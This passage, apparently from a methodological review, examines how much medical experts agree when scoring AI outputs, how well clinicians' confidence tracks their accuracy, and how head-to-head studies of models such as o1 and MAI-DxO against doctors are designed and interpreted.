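Agreement is much lower when experts score free text. Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, built 12 diabetes cases from real glucose-monitor recordings and invented patient descriptions. Six senior British diabetes specialists each answered 12 patient questions on each of two cases, and a system running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered the same questions. Three specialists then scored each of the 288 answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, and nobody scored their own. They saw the answers without their source, but guessed it correctly in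 81% of ratings.

For overall quality, the ICC for a single rater was 0.27, so about a quarter of the variation in one specialist's scores reflected differences between the answers. The specialists agreed most on empathy and on whether the advice was practical (0.32 each), and least on clinical accuracy (0.09). One reason may be that most accuracy scores were high, so they varied little between answers.

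Even the ICC of 0.27 overstates how well the specialists could tell a good answer from a poor one when both came from the same source. Part of their agreement comes from rating the AI's answers higher on average (4.37) than the clinicians' (3.58). The ICC was 0.15 among the AI's answers alone and 0.05 among the clinicians'. Both are very low, and Guo and colleagues could not rule out that the difference between them was due to chance.

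Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, studied advice where a mistake can be fatal. They wrote messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from ADHD to suicidal thoughts, and collected 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes reviewing the scoring guide, practising on examples and discussing their differences. Each then scored every reply alone, without knowing which model had written it, on two five-point scales for harm and six for quality. The single-rater intraclass correlations (ICCs) ranged from 0.09 to 0.30.

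| Subject and quality rated | One rater | Mean of three raters |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes: clinical accuracy | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Diabetes: empathy | 0.324 | 0.590 |
| Diabetes: overall quality | 0.272 | 0.529 |
| Mental health: boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Mental health: likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Mental health: severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Mental health: active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |
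| Mental health: all ratings pooled | 0.269 | 0.525 |

Researchers describe similar levels of agreement differently. Guo and colleagues call a single-rater ICC of 0.272 "fair", while Jafari and colleagues call 0.269 "poor", following a common convention in which "fair" starts at 0.40 and "excellent" at 0.75.

The psychiatrists' scores spread most widely on some of the most dangerous subjects. The average deviation was about 0.60 points on replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.57 on self-harm and 0.46 on ADHD. The 0.14-point difference between suicide and ADHD is probably real, but small. Disagreement depended much more on which quality they were rating. On "boundaries", meaning how clearly a reply stated the AI's limits, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Another gave 170 replies a 4, and the first psychiatrist gave 163 of those a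 2.

### Why some studies find near-perfect agreement

Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, report 99.8% agreement among experts. MKA is a Google DeepMind benchmark that tests AI agents on professional work such as engineering reports and financial spreadsheets. For 50 tasks, three experts in the relevant field marked the agent's work against a list of pass-or-fail criteria. Chance explains little of the agreement (Fleiss' kappa was 0.996). Singh and colleagues attribute the agreement to the criteria, which specify objective checks such as a computed value, a tolerance or a required field.

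By contrast, agreement between experts was only 70.8% in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of work from 44 occupations. Experts compared a model's whole piece of work with a human professional's and said which they preferred, or declared a tie. Two graders who made the same choice counted as full agreement, opposite choices as none, and a tie against a preference as half. Graders who chose at random would have scored 50% if they never declared a tie, and 56% if they used all three answers equally often, so 70.8% is a modest result.

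Graders were asked different kinds of question in the two benchmarks, which probably explains much of the difference between 99.8% agreement in MKA and 70.8% in GDPval. A GDPval grader has to decide how much a formatting error matters compared with a missing paragraph. In MKA, one expert had already written each task's criteria and weighted each criterion from 1 to 5, and a second expert had reviewed the task. The near-unanimity of MKA's three graders shows that they could apply those criteria consistently, but not that three other experts would have written the same ones.

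The same effect appears within a single specialty. In *Clinical Value of RNA Sequencing–Based Classifiers*, a study of 405 breast tumours, pairs of pathologists' readings agreed 97.3% of the time on whether a tumour had oestrogen receptors (kappa 0.92). They agreed 74.8% of the time on the tumour's grade, which requires judging how abnormal the cells look (kappa 0.58).

Narrow questions can produce agreement in mental health too. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) worked with psychologists and psychiatrists to write seven yes-or-no questions about replies to users with psychosis, such as whether the reply validates a delusion. They tried the questions on practice cases and rewrote the questions that produced poor agreement. Two raters then reached a kappa of 0.80 on 448 judgments. This suggests that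 rater training helps when it settles what the questions mean. Jafari's psychiatrists had 90 minutes of practice, but it did not settle this for them.

But a narrow question can also build one side of a dispute into the ratings without anyone noticing. Reese and colleagues count any actionable advice to a user with psychosis as a possible safety problem, because nobody has shown that language models can give such advice safely. Under Jafari and colleagues' scoring guide, responses score higher for including practical next steps. Raters could apply either rule consistently, so high agreement would not show which rule is better for patients.

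Measured agreement also depends on the mix of work being scored. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026), five senior specialists scored reports by 60 physicians and 16 language models. The ICC of their average prescription score was 0.87 across all reports but only 0.67 across the physicians' reports. For a single specialist, it would be about 0.57 and 0.29 respectively. Some of the models were very poor (one gave the same diagnosis in 42 of 60 cases), and experts can easily agree that such work is worse than a competent doctor's.

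Experts tend to agree less about the work of AI systems as those systems approach expert level. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad AI answers to health questions and split on those in between.

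### Slips, thresholds and clinical philosophies

Experts disagree for at least three reasons, which need different remedies. One is a slip, which the expert would accept as a mistake after a second look. Krause and colleagues also had three general ophthalmologists grade the retinal photographs, and a retina specialist examined the 193 images on which their majority verdict differed from the specialists' consensus. In 69 cases, the ophthalmologists had missed or undercounted microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels. In another 39, the two groups disagreed about whether a mark was real or an artefact, such as dust on the lens. These two causes account for 56% of the disagreements.

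Experts may also see the same thing but use different cut-offs. Some of the retina specialists had referred patients for swelling of the central retina if fatty deposits lay within two optic disc diameters of its centre, while the study's limit was one. (The optic disc is where the optic nerve leaves the eye.) The specialists also found that the official definitions didn't clearly separate moderate from severe disease in some images. Many of the disputes disappeared once they had agreed on more precise definitions. In breast pathology, the difficulty lies partly in the disease itself. An editorial co-written by David Rimm of Yale, quoted in CLP, describes a continuum from normal tissue to invasive cancer that doctors must divide into categories to choose a treatment.

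Lastly, experts can hold different but reasoned views of good care. When Jafari and colleagues interviewed their psychiatrists, one said the first question was always whether a reply could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make them close the chat. The third emphasised cultural context, and gave high marks for boundaries only if a reply explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The first was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. These two psychiatrists could reread all 360 replies with perfect attention and still score them differently.

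The evidence that the psychiatrists' philosophies caused most of their disagreement is suggestive but limited. Only one psychiatrist represented each philosophy, so the study can't separate the effect of a philosophy from one person's habits. The psychiatrists explained their reasoning after scoring, and their explanations may be neater than the reasoning they used. Because each of them scored every reply only once, we also don't know how often they would have scored the same reply differently a second time.

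The paper is also inconsistent about the harm scales. It first says that 5 is the best score on every scale, but later takes the third psychiatrist's high harm scores to mean that this psychiatrist saw more harm. If 5 did mean the least harm, the psychiatrist who was strictest about disclaimers was also the least worried about harm, which fits less well with the idea that this psychiatrist was stricter overall.

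By contrast, Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity explained just 2.4% of the variance in HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with physician-written scoring criteria, so few physicians can have been consistently strict or lenient. Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. If physicians would otherwise have disagreed on 20% of judgments, that increase would raise the figure to about 39%. Even so, these two problems explained only about 3% of the total variance, and most of the disagreement remains unexplained.

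### Averages, votes and discussion

The case for averaging is strongest when experts make independent slips. If one rater's ICC is *r*, the ICC for the mean of *k* raters is:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

By this formula, the figure of 0.27 for one diabetes specialist rises to 0.53 for three, and it would take nine specialists to exceed 0.75. For clinical accuracy, where the figure for a single rater is 0.087, it would take 32 raters to exceed 0.75.

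It would also take 32 psychiatrists to reach 0.75 on boundaries, but their average would show only what psychiatrists like these think of a reply on balance. It would change if the researchers recruited more people who insist on an explicit disclaimer. An average over 32 diabetes specialists, by contrast, might come close to the truth about whether an answer reads a glucose trace correctly.

Jafari and colleagues argue that an average of clinicians' scores can represent a position that none of them holds. Averaging also discards useful information. Suppose one psychiatrist gives a reply a 4 and another gives it a 2 because it doesn't say that it comes from an AI. The average of 3 suggests a mediocre reply, but a reader who sees both scores and the reasons for them can tell that adding a sentence saying so might satisfy the second psychiatrist without troubling the first.

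Averaging the experts' scores is still defensible on practical grounds, because a developer must release some version of the system and, without a rule for combining opinions, could simply follow the expert who is easiest to satisfy. Some of the philosophical disputes are also partly factual. "There's no blood test for a good response," one of the psychiatrists said, but researchers could measure whether a cold reply stops people from seeking help. Until they do, the disagreement shows where evidence is missing, and averaging the scores would hide that.

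Experts usually settle disputed cases by voting, asking a senior colleague or discussing them. A vote keeps the judgments independent and takes little effort, but it fails when one person notices something that two others overlook. If the three retina specialists had missed cases independently of one another, a vote would have caught about 87% of moderate or worse disease, close to the 88.1% it did catch. Most of their misses therefore look like independent errors, which discussion can correct once one person points out the sign. Discussion changed 113 of the 1,813 majority grades, 97 of them towards more severe disease.

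Discussion also has drawbacks. The retina specialists discussed only images on which they had differed, so discussion could not correct cases where all three had missed the same sign. People may also defer to a senior or persistent colleague, and Jafari and colleagues warn that if a panel talks for long enough, its agreement may reflect conformity. Having a senior colleague settle disagreements takes less time, but the reference label for every disputed case then comes from a single rater.

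When an expert panel settles on one answer by vote or discussion, that answer also hides how much the experts disagreed, unless the researchers keep the original ratings. *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures for Automated Differentiation* describes three pathologists who read 240 slides independently and then held several meetings and webinars to agree on a diagnosis for each slide. In the resulting answer key, a diagnosis that all three reached immediately looks the same as one they reached only after long debate.

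How researchers handle disagreement between experts should depend on its cause. Abou Mrad and colleagues want researchers to state, for each criterion, whether disagreement signals an error or a defensible difference. Reviewers should settle disputes about matters of fact, such as whether a clinical note kept an instruction to seek emergency care. Where reasonable clinicians can differ, researchers should keep the separate ratings and check whether another defensible set of labels would change their conclusions. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their clinical philosophy before they start, and sending the replies they disagree about most to a human for review.

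### Falling "within the range of clinicians"

The more clinicians disagree, the easier it is for a system's judgments to fall within the range of theirs. If a boundary score of 3 or higher counted as a pass, the most lenient psychiatrist, whose scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5, would pass all the replies, while the strictest would pass at most 8%. An automated grader could therefore pass almost any share of the replies and still fall within the psychiatrists' range.

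Recruiting more clinicians does not solve this, because it can only widen the range between the most lenient and the strictest. It is better to compare the system with a typical clinician, as the averaging replacement test does, and to report results separately for cases where the clinicians agreed and cases where they split, since an outlying judgment is more worrying when the clinicians were unanimous.

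The range should also come from clinicians who work the way the system's users do. Krause's specialists said their discussions were more precise than everyday practice, so a system that matched their consensus would be stricter than most of the doctors it might work beside. But a system could fall within the range of the grades they first gave individually and still miss a quarter of the cases of moderate or worse disease.

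A system can score every case within the range of clinicians' scores and still behave unlike any one clinician. It might mark down one reply about suicide for lacking an explicit disclaimer but not mark down the next for the same omission, and each score would match some psychiatrist's. To detect this, researchers would need to have several clinicians rate the same cases, keep every rating, and compare the system's pattern of judgments across many cases with each clinician's.

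## How well experts know when they are wrong

Errors and disagreements would do less harm if experts could tell which of their judgments were unreliable, because they could then get help with those. Researchers test this by measuring calibration, which is how closely experts' stated confidence matches how often they are right. The table shows a hypothetical doctor who assigns a probability to each of 300 diagnoses.

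| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | None |
| 80% | 100 | 70 | 10 points |
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 15 points |

This doctor is well calibrated when unsure but overconfident when nearly certain. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of diagnoses in each row, is 8.3 points. Researchers call this the expected calibration error (ECE) and would write it as 0.083.

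Confidence can have a low ECE without being useful. Someone who is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero, but gives no clue about which answers are wrong. For this reason, *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), a study of language models on a Spanish medical examination, also reports the area under the curve (AUROC) for confidence. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer was given with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 1 means confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

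### Doctors' confidence

In one experiment, 118 general internists in the United States diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder. They received the information in four stages, from the patient's history to the definitive tests, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10 after each. They were right in 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. A rating of 6.4 doesn't necessarily mean that a doctor expects to be right 64% of the time, so these figures don't measure overconfidence exactly. The more confident the doctors were, the fewer further tests they requested.

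Other professions show much the same thing. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, 70% of participants answered the best-recognised case correctly, and confidence averaged 7.2 out of 10. On the worst-recognised case, 35% were right, and confidence averaged 6.3. The physiotherapists in *Effect of Intolerance of Uncertainty and Resource Consumption on Therapeutic Strategies* rated their confidence at an average of about 62 out of 100 on two harder cases of back pain. No more than 44% of them chose the same diagnosis on either case, so most must have been wrong. On an easy case, where 94.5% chose the same diagnosis, their confidence was only 76.

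*Do physicians know when their diagnoses are correct?* (Friedman, Gatti and colleagues, 2005) tested 72 senior medical students, 72 residents and 72 senior doctors, who each diagnosed nine difficult internal-medicine cases from a set of 36. *You think the diagnosis is correct*, an article in Today's Hospitalist, reports that when the doctors' confidence did not match their correctness, they were overconfident just over 35% of the time and underconfident just over 64% of the time. Friedman told the magazine that needless doubt can also do harm, because a doctor may seek advice that overturns a correct diagnosis.

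Autopsies provide a stronger reference standard than another doctor's opinion. In *Should we confirm our clinical diagnostic certainty by autopsies?*, Podbregar, Voga and Krivec (2001) grouped 126 patients who died in an intensive care unit by how certain the diagnosis had been before death. The first column of results comes from a conference abstract on the same patients, *Diagnostic accuracy in the medical intensive care unit* (2001).

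| Certainty before death | Autopsy confirmed the diagnosis | Autopsy found a fatal but potentially treatable error |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60.3% | 8.7% |
| Minor doubt | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| Major doubt | 34.2% | 10.5% |

Podbregar and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that no level of certainty could predict what the autopsy would find. The abstract lists the differences in the first column as not significant, but a chi-square test on the patient counts implied by these percentages shows that chance alone would produce a spread this large about 3% of the time. Certainty did not track the gravest errors, but there were only 12, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. *Autopsy Revelation*, a commentary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, cites other studies in which clinicians had little or no ability to predict which autopsies would bring surprises.

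How difficult a doctor finds a case may be a better warning of error than how confident the doctor is. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment with internal-medicine residents, differences in average confidence explained only about 3% of the differences in accuracy between residents. But the residents rated the cases they got wrong as more complex than the ones they got right, and reported putting more effort into them. They made little use of this signal. They wanted to consult other resources in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, a study of facial melanoma, accuracy was somewhat related to how difficult participants found a lesion but did not seem to be related to their confidence.

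### Case selection and feedback

Berner and Graber (2008) point out in *Overconfidence as a cause of diagnostic error in medicine* that most diagnoses are correct. Researchers who want to study errors therefore have to look for unusual cases, which can make a well-calibrated doctor look overconfident. Suppose a doctor is 90% sure of each of 1,000 diagnoses, and 900 of them are correct. If researchers build a test from 50 of the correct diagnoses and 50 of the incorrect ones, the doctor will still be 90% sure of each but will score 50%.

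The same effect could explain why confidence hardly differs between easy and hard cases. If the hard cases are rare diseases that look like common ones, a doctor who judges by appearances will be equally sure of both, and will usually be right in everyday practice. Autopsy studies also have a selection problem. Of the 1,331 patients in Podbregar's unit, 270 died, and fewer than half of those had an autopsy. The results could not include patients who recovered because their doctors were right.

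Studies of ordinary patients avoid much of this. *Tracing the decision-making process of physicians with a Decision Process Matrix* followed residents through 55 hospital cases. The residents rated about two-thirds of their final diagnoses "practically certain", the highest possible rating, and 93% of their diagnoses matched the senior physician's. Their confidence therefore looks justified, although the senior physician may have made some of the same mistakes.

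Weather forecasters are the usual example of well-calibrated experts. When they give a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. They make the same kind of forecast every day and find out within a day or so whether it was right. An emergency doctor who sends a patient home may never learn what was wrong, and AHRQ PSNet notes that the vast majority of patients never have the tests that would settle the diagnosis. Good calibration on one task is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on another with slower feedback. Even on a single task, confidence may depend on the test conditions. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, confidence rose slightly when participants saw what they took to be AI advice.

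### Doctors and models on the same cases

Researchers can tell whether a system's confidence ratings are as informative as a doctor's only by collecting both on the same cases. *Comparison of physician and artificial intelligence-based symptom checker diagnostic accuracy* did this with rheumatologists and Ada, a symptom-checking app. Ada's top diagnosis was right in 54% of 132 assessments and the rheumatologists' in 32%. The rheumatologists put their chance of being right at 61% on average when the correct diagnosis was among their top three, and 55% when it was not. Their confidence averaged about 57% overall, although their top three included the correct diagnosis only 42% of the time. Ada had a worse fault, giving higher probabilities to wrong diagnoses than to right ones in difficult cases.

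*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) tested three newer models. On 318 cases, each model's confidence in its first choice averaged 4.1 to 4.2 on a five-point scale and was nearly the same whether dermatologists had found the case easy or hard. A clinic that referred patients whenever the model reported low confidence would miss the cases that dermatologists were unsure about. The study counted a diagnosis as supported if at least one of three dermatologists had listed it, so it cannot show whether the dermatologists were right to be unsure.

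Some models do better, at least on average. The medical model in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) had to choose between probable Alzheimer-type disease and cognitive impairment related to depression. It was right in 93.5% of trials with an average confidence of 78.4%, and its AUROC was 0.876. These figures suggest that the model was underconfident overall and that its confidence tended to be lower when it was wrong. But its errors clustered in moderate Alzheimer-type cases with conflicting evidence, where it was more confident than its accuracy justified. Newer or nominally stronger GPT models were not necessarily better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones.

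Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in calibration. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), two versions of Meta's Llama model answered 95.7% and 95.0% of questions correctly, but the more accurate version had an expected calibration error of 0.123, compared with 0.039 for the other.

### Answering without knowing

A model can also decline to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models do so with factual questions from fields including health, law and software. Its "hallucination rate", as Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it, is:

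wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

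The formula leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 59% does not mean 59% of a model's answers are wrong. Artificial Analysis also publishes each model's accuracy and a net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The approximate figures in the next table follow from the accuracy and net score.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
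| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 |

Fable 5.1 and Argon have the same net score, although Fable gives 20 more right answers per hundred questions and about ten times as many wrong ones. They tie because the score gives right and wrong answers equal weight. If a wrong answer did three times as much harm as a right one did good, and the score were weighted to match, Argon would score 42 and Fable 2. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives factual accuracy a weight of 10% in its overall ranking of models and avoiding wrong guesses 5%, so a model with a strong tendency to guess can still rank high.

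No doctors took this test, so it cannot show whether they would guess less. Its questions are also about facts, not patients. The test does show that a developer cannot assume a capable model will refrain from guessing when it lacks the answer.

### Scoring the right to abstain

Doctors who are unsure can order a test, wait to see how the illness develops or refer the patient. Tests that require a diagnosis for every case omit these options. In *The potential benefit of artificial intelligence regarding clinical decision-making*, doctors judging wrist injuries could ask for a CT image, consult a senior physician (who supplied the correct diagnosis) or answer "I don't know". The researchers excluded the "I don't know" answers from sensitivity and specificity but counted them as wrong in the average score. Excluding them inflates the scores of doctors who answer only easy cases, while counting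 them as wrong means that a guess can never score worse than "I don't know".

A better method is to weight errors and referrals separately. Suppose a doctor and a model would each diagnose 900 of the same 1,000 patients correctly. The doctor is 97.5% sure about 800 patients and right about 780 of them, and 60% sure about the other 200 and right about 120. The model is 90% sure about every patient. If an error is five times as bad as a referral, referral is worthwhile when the chance of being wrong is above 20%. The doctor therefore refers the 200 doubtful patients and the model refers nobody. For now, assume the specialist who sees the referred patients is always right.

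| Measure | Doctor | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if forced to answer | 90% | 90% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC for confidence | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.068 | 0.090 |
| Patients referred | 200 | 0 |
| Errors among patients not referred | 20 | 100 |
| Total cost, in referrals | 300 | 500 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The doctor does better on the Brier score and AUROC, but there is no difference in accuracy or ECE.

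The doctor's advantage depends on the help available. If the specialist is right about only 80% of the referred patients, 40 more errors remain and the doctor's total cost rises to 500, the same as the model's. The advantage also depends on how well the doctor's doubts pick out the wrong diagnoses. A doctor who referred 68% of the wrong diagnoses and 59% of the right ones, the rates at which the residents wanted to consult other resources, would refer 599 patients and still make 32 errors, for a total cost of 759, well above the model's. This comparison is harsh because looking something up costs less than a referral, but it shows why researchers should measure whether experts' doubts are useful instead of assuming so.

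To compare how well experts and a system identify their own likely errors, researchers could ask both for a diagnosis, the probability that it is right, and a decision to act, test or refer in each case. They should decide how heavily to penalise errors, tests and referrals before seeing the results, and compare the errors that remain when both refer the same share of patients. A system that refers half of its patients will usually make fewer errors on the rest than a doctor who refers a tenth, even if its probabilities are no better at showing which diagnoses are likely to be wrong.

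## Head-to-head tests of AI against experts

The best-known head-to-head tests compare only answers, not confidence or referrals. Wei and colleagues doubt that most published baselines can support even that comparison. They studied how psychologists, economists and political scientists compare groups of people, and wrote recommendations for designing, running and reporting a human baseline. They then used these recommendations as a checklist to review 115 baselines. In a summary for general readers, they say that most of the comparisons "aren't very trustworthy" and mention two common faults.

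One problem with head-to-head tests is that researchers test too few people. Another is that the people and the model are, in effect, doing different tasks. For example, Microsoft's MAI-DxO and 21 doctors diagnosed the same patients, but Nori and colleagues had developed MAI-DxO on 248 earlier cases from the same journal series, while the doctors worked through a chat window built for the study.

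A separate reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Developers who follow it report how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They also report the participants' scores, the resources they could use, and any differences between the human and AI tests. A developer without a human baseline has to explain why and offer another point of reference. These details are just as useful in medical studies, where differences in them can change a result by ten points or more.

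### Two doctors and 76 emergency patients

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, compared OpenAI's o1 model with two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors). The researchers randomly selected 76 patients from the emergency department of a Boston teaching hospital and used the text of their real records. The model and the doctors each listed up to five possible diagnoses at triage, again after an emergency doctor's first examination, and again on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other attending physicians scored the lists without knowing their source.

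The table gives the number of patients for whom a list contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it, calculated from the published percentages.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| First examination | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| Admission | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences between o1 and the doctors at the first two stages but not at admission. The grading seems fair to both sides. When asked whether a list came from a person or a model, one grader answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%. The graders gave the same score to only 54% of the lists (kappa 0.51). But if neither knew whose list it was, their inconsistency should have made any difference harder to detect instead of creating one.

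The weak point of the comparison is that it included only two physicians. If half of all comparable physicians would do better than o1, two picked at random would both score below it a quarter of the time. Even if 77% would do better, both would score below it about 5% of the time (0.23²). This calculation ignores the size of o1's lead, but including it hardly helps, because two scores are too few to estimate how much physicians vary. A standard 95% confidence interval for the average physician's score at triage, calculated from the two scores of 55.3% and 50.0%, runs from 19% to 86%.

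At admission, the result depends heavily on which doctor is the baseline. The model beat Physician 1 by two patients and Physician 2 by nine. If the researchers had recruited only one of these doctors, they might have reported near-parity or a clear win for the model.

Confidence intervals in head-to-head tests often leave out the uncertainty that comes from which clinicians took part. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, a Warsaw study with eight physicians, the Doctorina system matched the reference diagnosis in 82% of 150 cases and the physicians in 57%. The researchers calculated the 95% interval for the gap, 17.7 to 32.7 points, by resampling the cases, so it shows how much the gap might change with other patients but not with eight other physicians. The gap also depends on what counts as a match, and it fell from 25 points to 12.3 when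 any diagnosis on the reference list of possibilities counted.

### Hundreds of doctors, but few cases

The "baseline of hundreds of physicians" in Brodeur and colleagues' abstract refers to their experiments with written cases, or vignettes, not to the emergency patients. For the experiments below, they compared o1-preview, an early version of the model, with results that earlier studies had collected from clinicians.

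| Task | Cases | Clinicians | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing next steps in treatment | 5 | 92 physicians, half with GPT-4 | Median score of 89% for o1-preview and 34% for physicians without GPT-4 |
| Diagnosing cases from a 1994 study | 6 | 50 physicians, half with GPT-4 | Median score of 97% for o1-preview and 74% for physicians without GPT-4 |
| Estimating the probability of disease | 5 | 553, including 61 nurse practitioners or physician assistants | o1-preview did about as well as GPT-4, and clinicians varied much more |

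These experiments had many clinicians but very few patients, unlike the emergency experiment, which had many patients and two doctors. More doctors can't make up for a shortage of cases, as the second row shows. After adjusting for repeated answers from the same doctors and on the same cases, Brodeur and colleagues estimate that o1-preview led by 20.2 points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 points behind to 40.9 ahead. They describe the performance as comparable. The result was much clearer on the treatment cases, where o1-preview led physicians without GPT-4 by 48.4 points, with an interval from 38.3 to 58.5.

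In another experiment, with 20 teaching cases, o1-preview got a perfect score for written reasoning on 78 of 80 attempts, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians. But it was not significantly better at listing the diagnoses a doctor must not miss. The abstract's claim that the model outperformed physicians "in all experiments" is too strong, given this result and the one for the 1994 cases. Arjun Manrai, a senior co-author, similarly said that the model "eclipsed both prior models and our physician baselines" (Fortune, 2026).

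Adam Rodman, another senior co-author, was more cautious when Narang (2026) interviewed him for *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* He said the basic claim was that the models' diagnostic performance holds up on real clinical data, not just on vignettes, and that this doesn't mean deploying a model would improve care. The emergency experiment supports the claim about performance well, since the model worked from unedited records and did about as well as the doctors or better. Brodeur and colleagues also call the experiment a proof of concept and point out that emergency doctors often care less about the exact diagnosis than about who needs treatment first and where each patient should go next.

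They also tested both sides on text alone, which suits a language model better than a doctor. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compared primary-care doctors with the AI co-clinician system in 120 telehealth encounters, 30 in each of four groups. The doctors equalled or beat the system in every domain. They scored 84% for their lists of possible diagnoses, against 73% for the system, and 90% for their management plans, against 82%. The system was furthest behind on empathy, checking what patients understood and taking a thorough history. With only 30 encounters per group, the uncertainty intervals for diagnosis and management overlap, so the doctors' lead on those two is uncertain. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that an AI system's lead on written records would carry over to a conversation with a patient.

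### What changed in the Microsoft study

MAI-DxO's reported advantage over doctors fell from fourfold in 2025 to "more than twice" in the *Science* version. *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor"; Park, 2026), an article on the Korean news site iNews24, gives the figures that explain the drop.

| Condition | 2025 version | *Science* version |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO, journal cases | 80% to 85.5% | 83% |
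| Doctors without references, journal cases | 19.9% | 22% |
| Doctors with textbooks and internet search, journal cases | Not tested | 36% |
| MAI-DxO, emergency admissions | Not tested | 80% |
| Doctors, emergency admissions | Not tested | 47% |

Microsoft mainly added a comparison with doctors who could look things up. The accuracy of the system and of doctors working from memory changed little. The system was about 3.7 times as accurate as doctors without references and 2.3 times as accurate as doctors with them, so the arithmetic behind both the old and new headlines is correct.

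Letting doctors use references closed a little under a quarter of the gap (14 of 61 points), assuming the two groups of doctors were otherwise alike. Some of those 14 points may not reflect better reasoning, because doctors with internet access could have found the published cases or read AI-written summaries in their search results. Hospital doctors can use both search engines and AI summaries, so the 36% figure is probably closer to ordinary practice, but it is a less clear measure of human skill.

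The choice of generalists probably explains some of the remaining 47 points. According to Park, the technology site TechCrunch also raised this objection. Nori and colleagues had conceded much of it in 2025, when they called their human results a "first-order approximation". They argued that no single doctor could be expected to master the full range of these cases, so a system that combines a generalist's breadth with specialists' depth is valuable. This is a good argument that the system can do something individual doctors can't, but it doesn't show that a patient would be better off with the system than with a hospital that has specialists.

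Fatigue or haste may also have lowered the doctors' scores. In the 2025 version, doctors completed an average of 36 cases each, which is about seven hours at 11.8 minutes per case. Doctors who ordered more tests tended to be right more often, although the relationship was weak. But the system did not outperform the doctors simply by ordering more tests. One version reached 79.9% accuracy at an estimated cost of $2,396 per patient, less than the doctors' average of $2,963. The version with 85.5% accuracy cost $7,184.

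The panel of simulated doctors doesn't explain most of the gap either. OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6% without it, and even the older GPT-4o did better than the best of the 21 doctors. Memorised answers are also unlikely to explain it, because most of the 56 test cases appeared after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on these newer cases as on the older ones.

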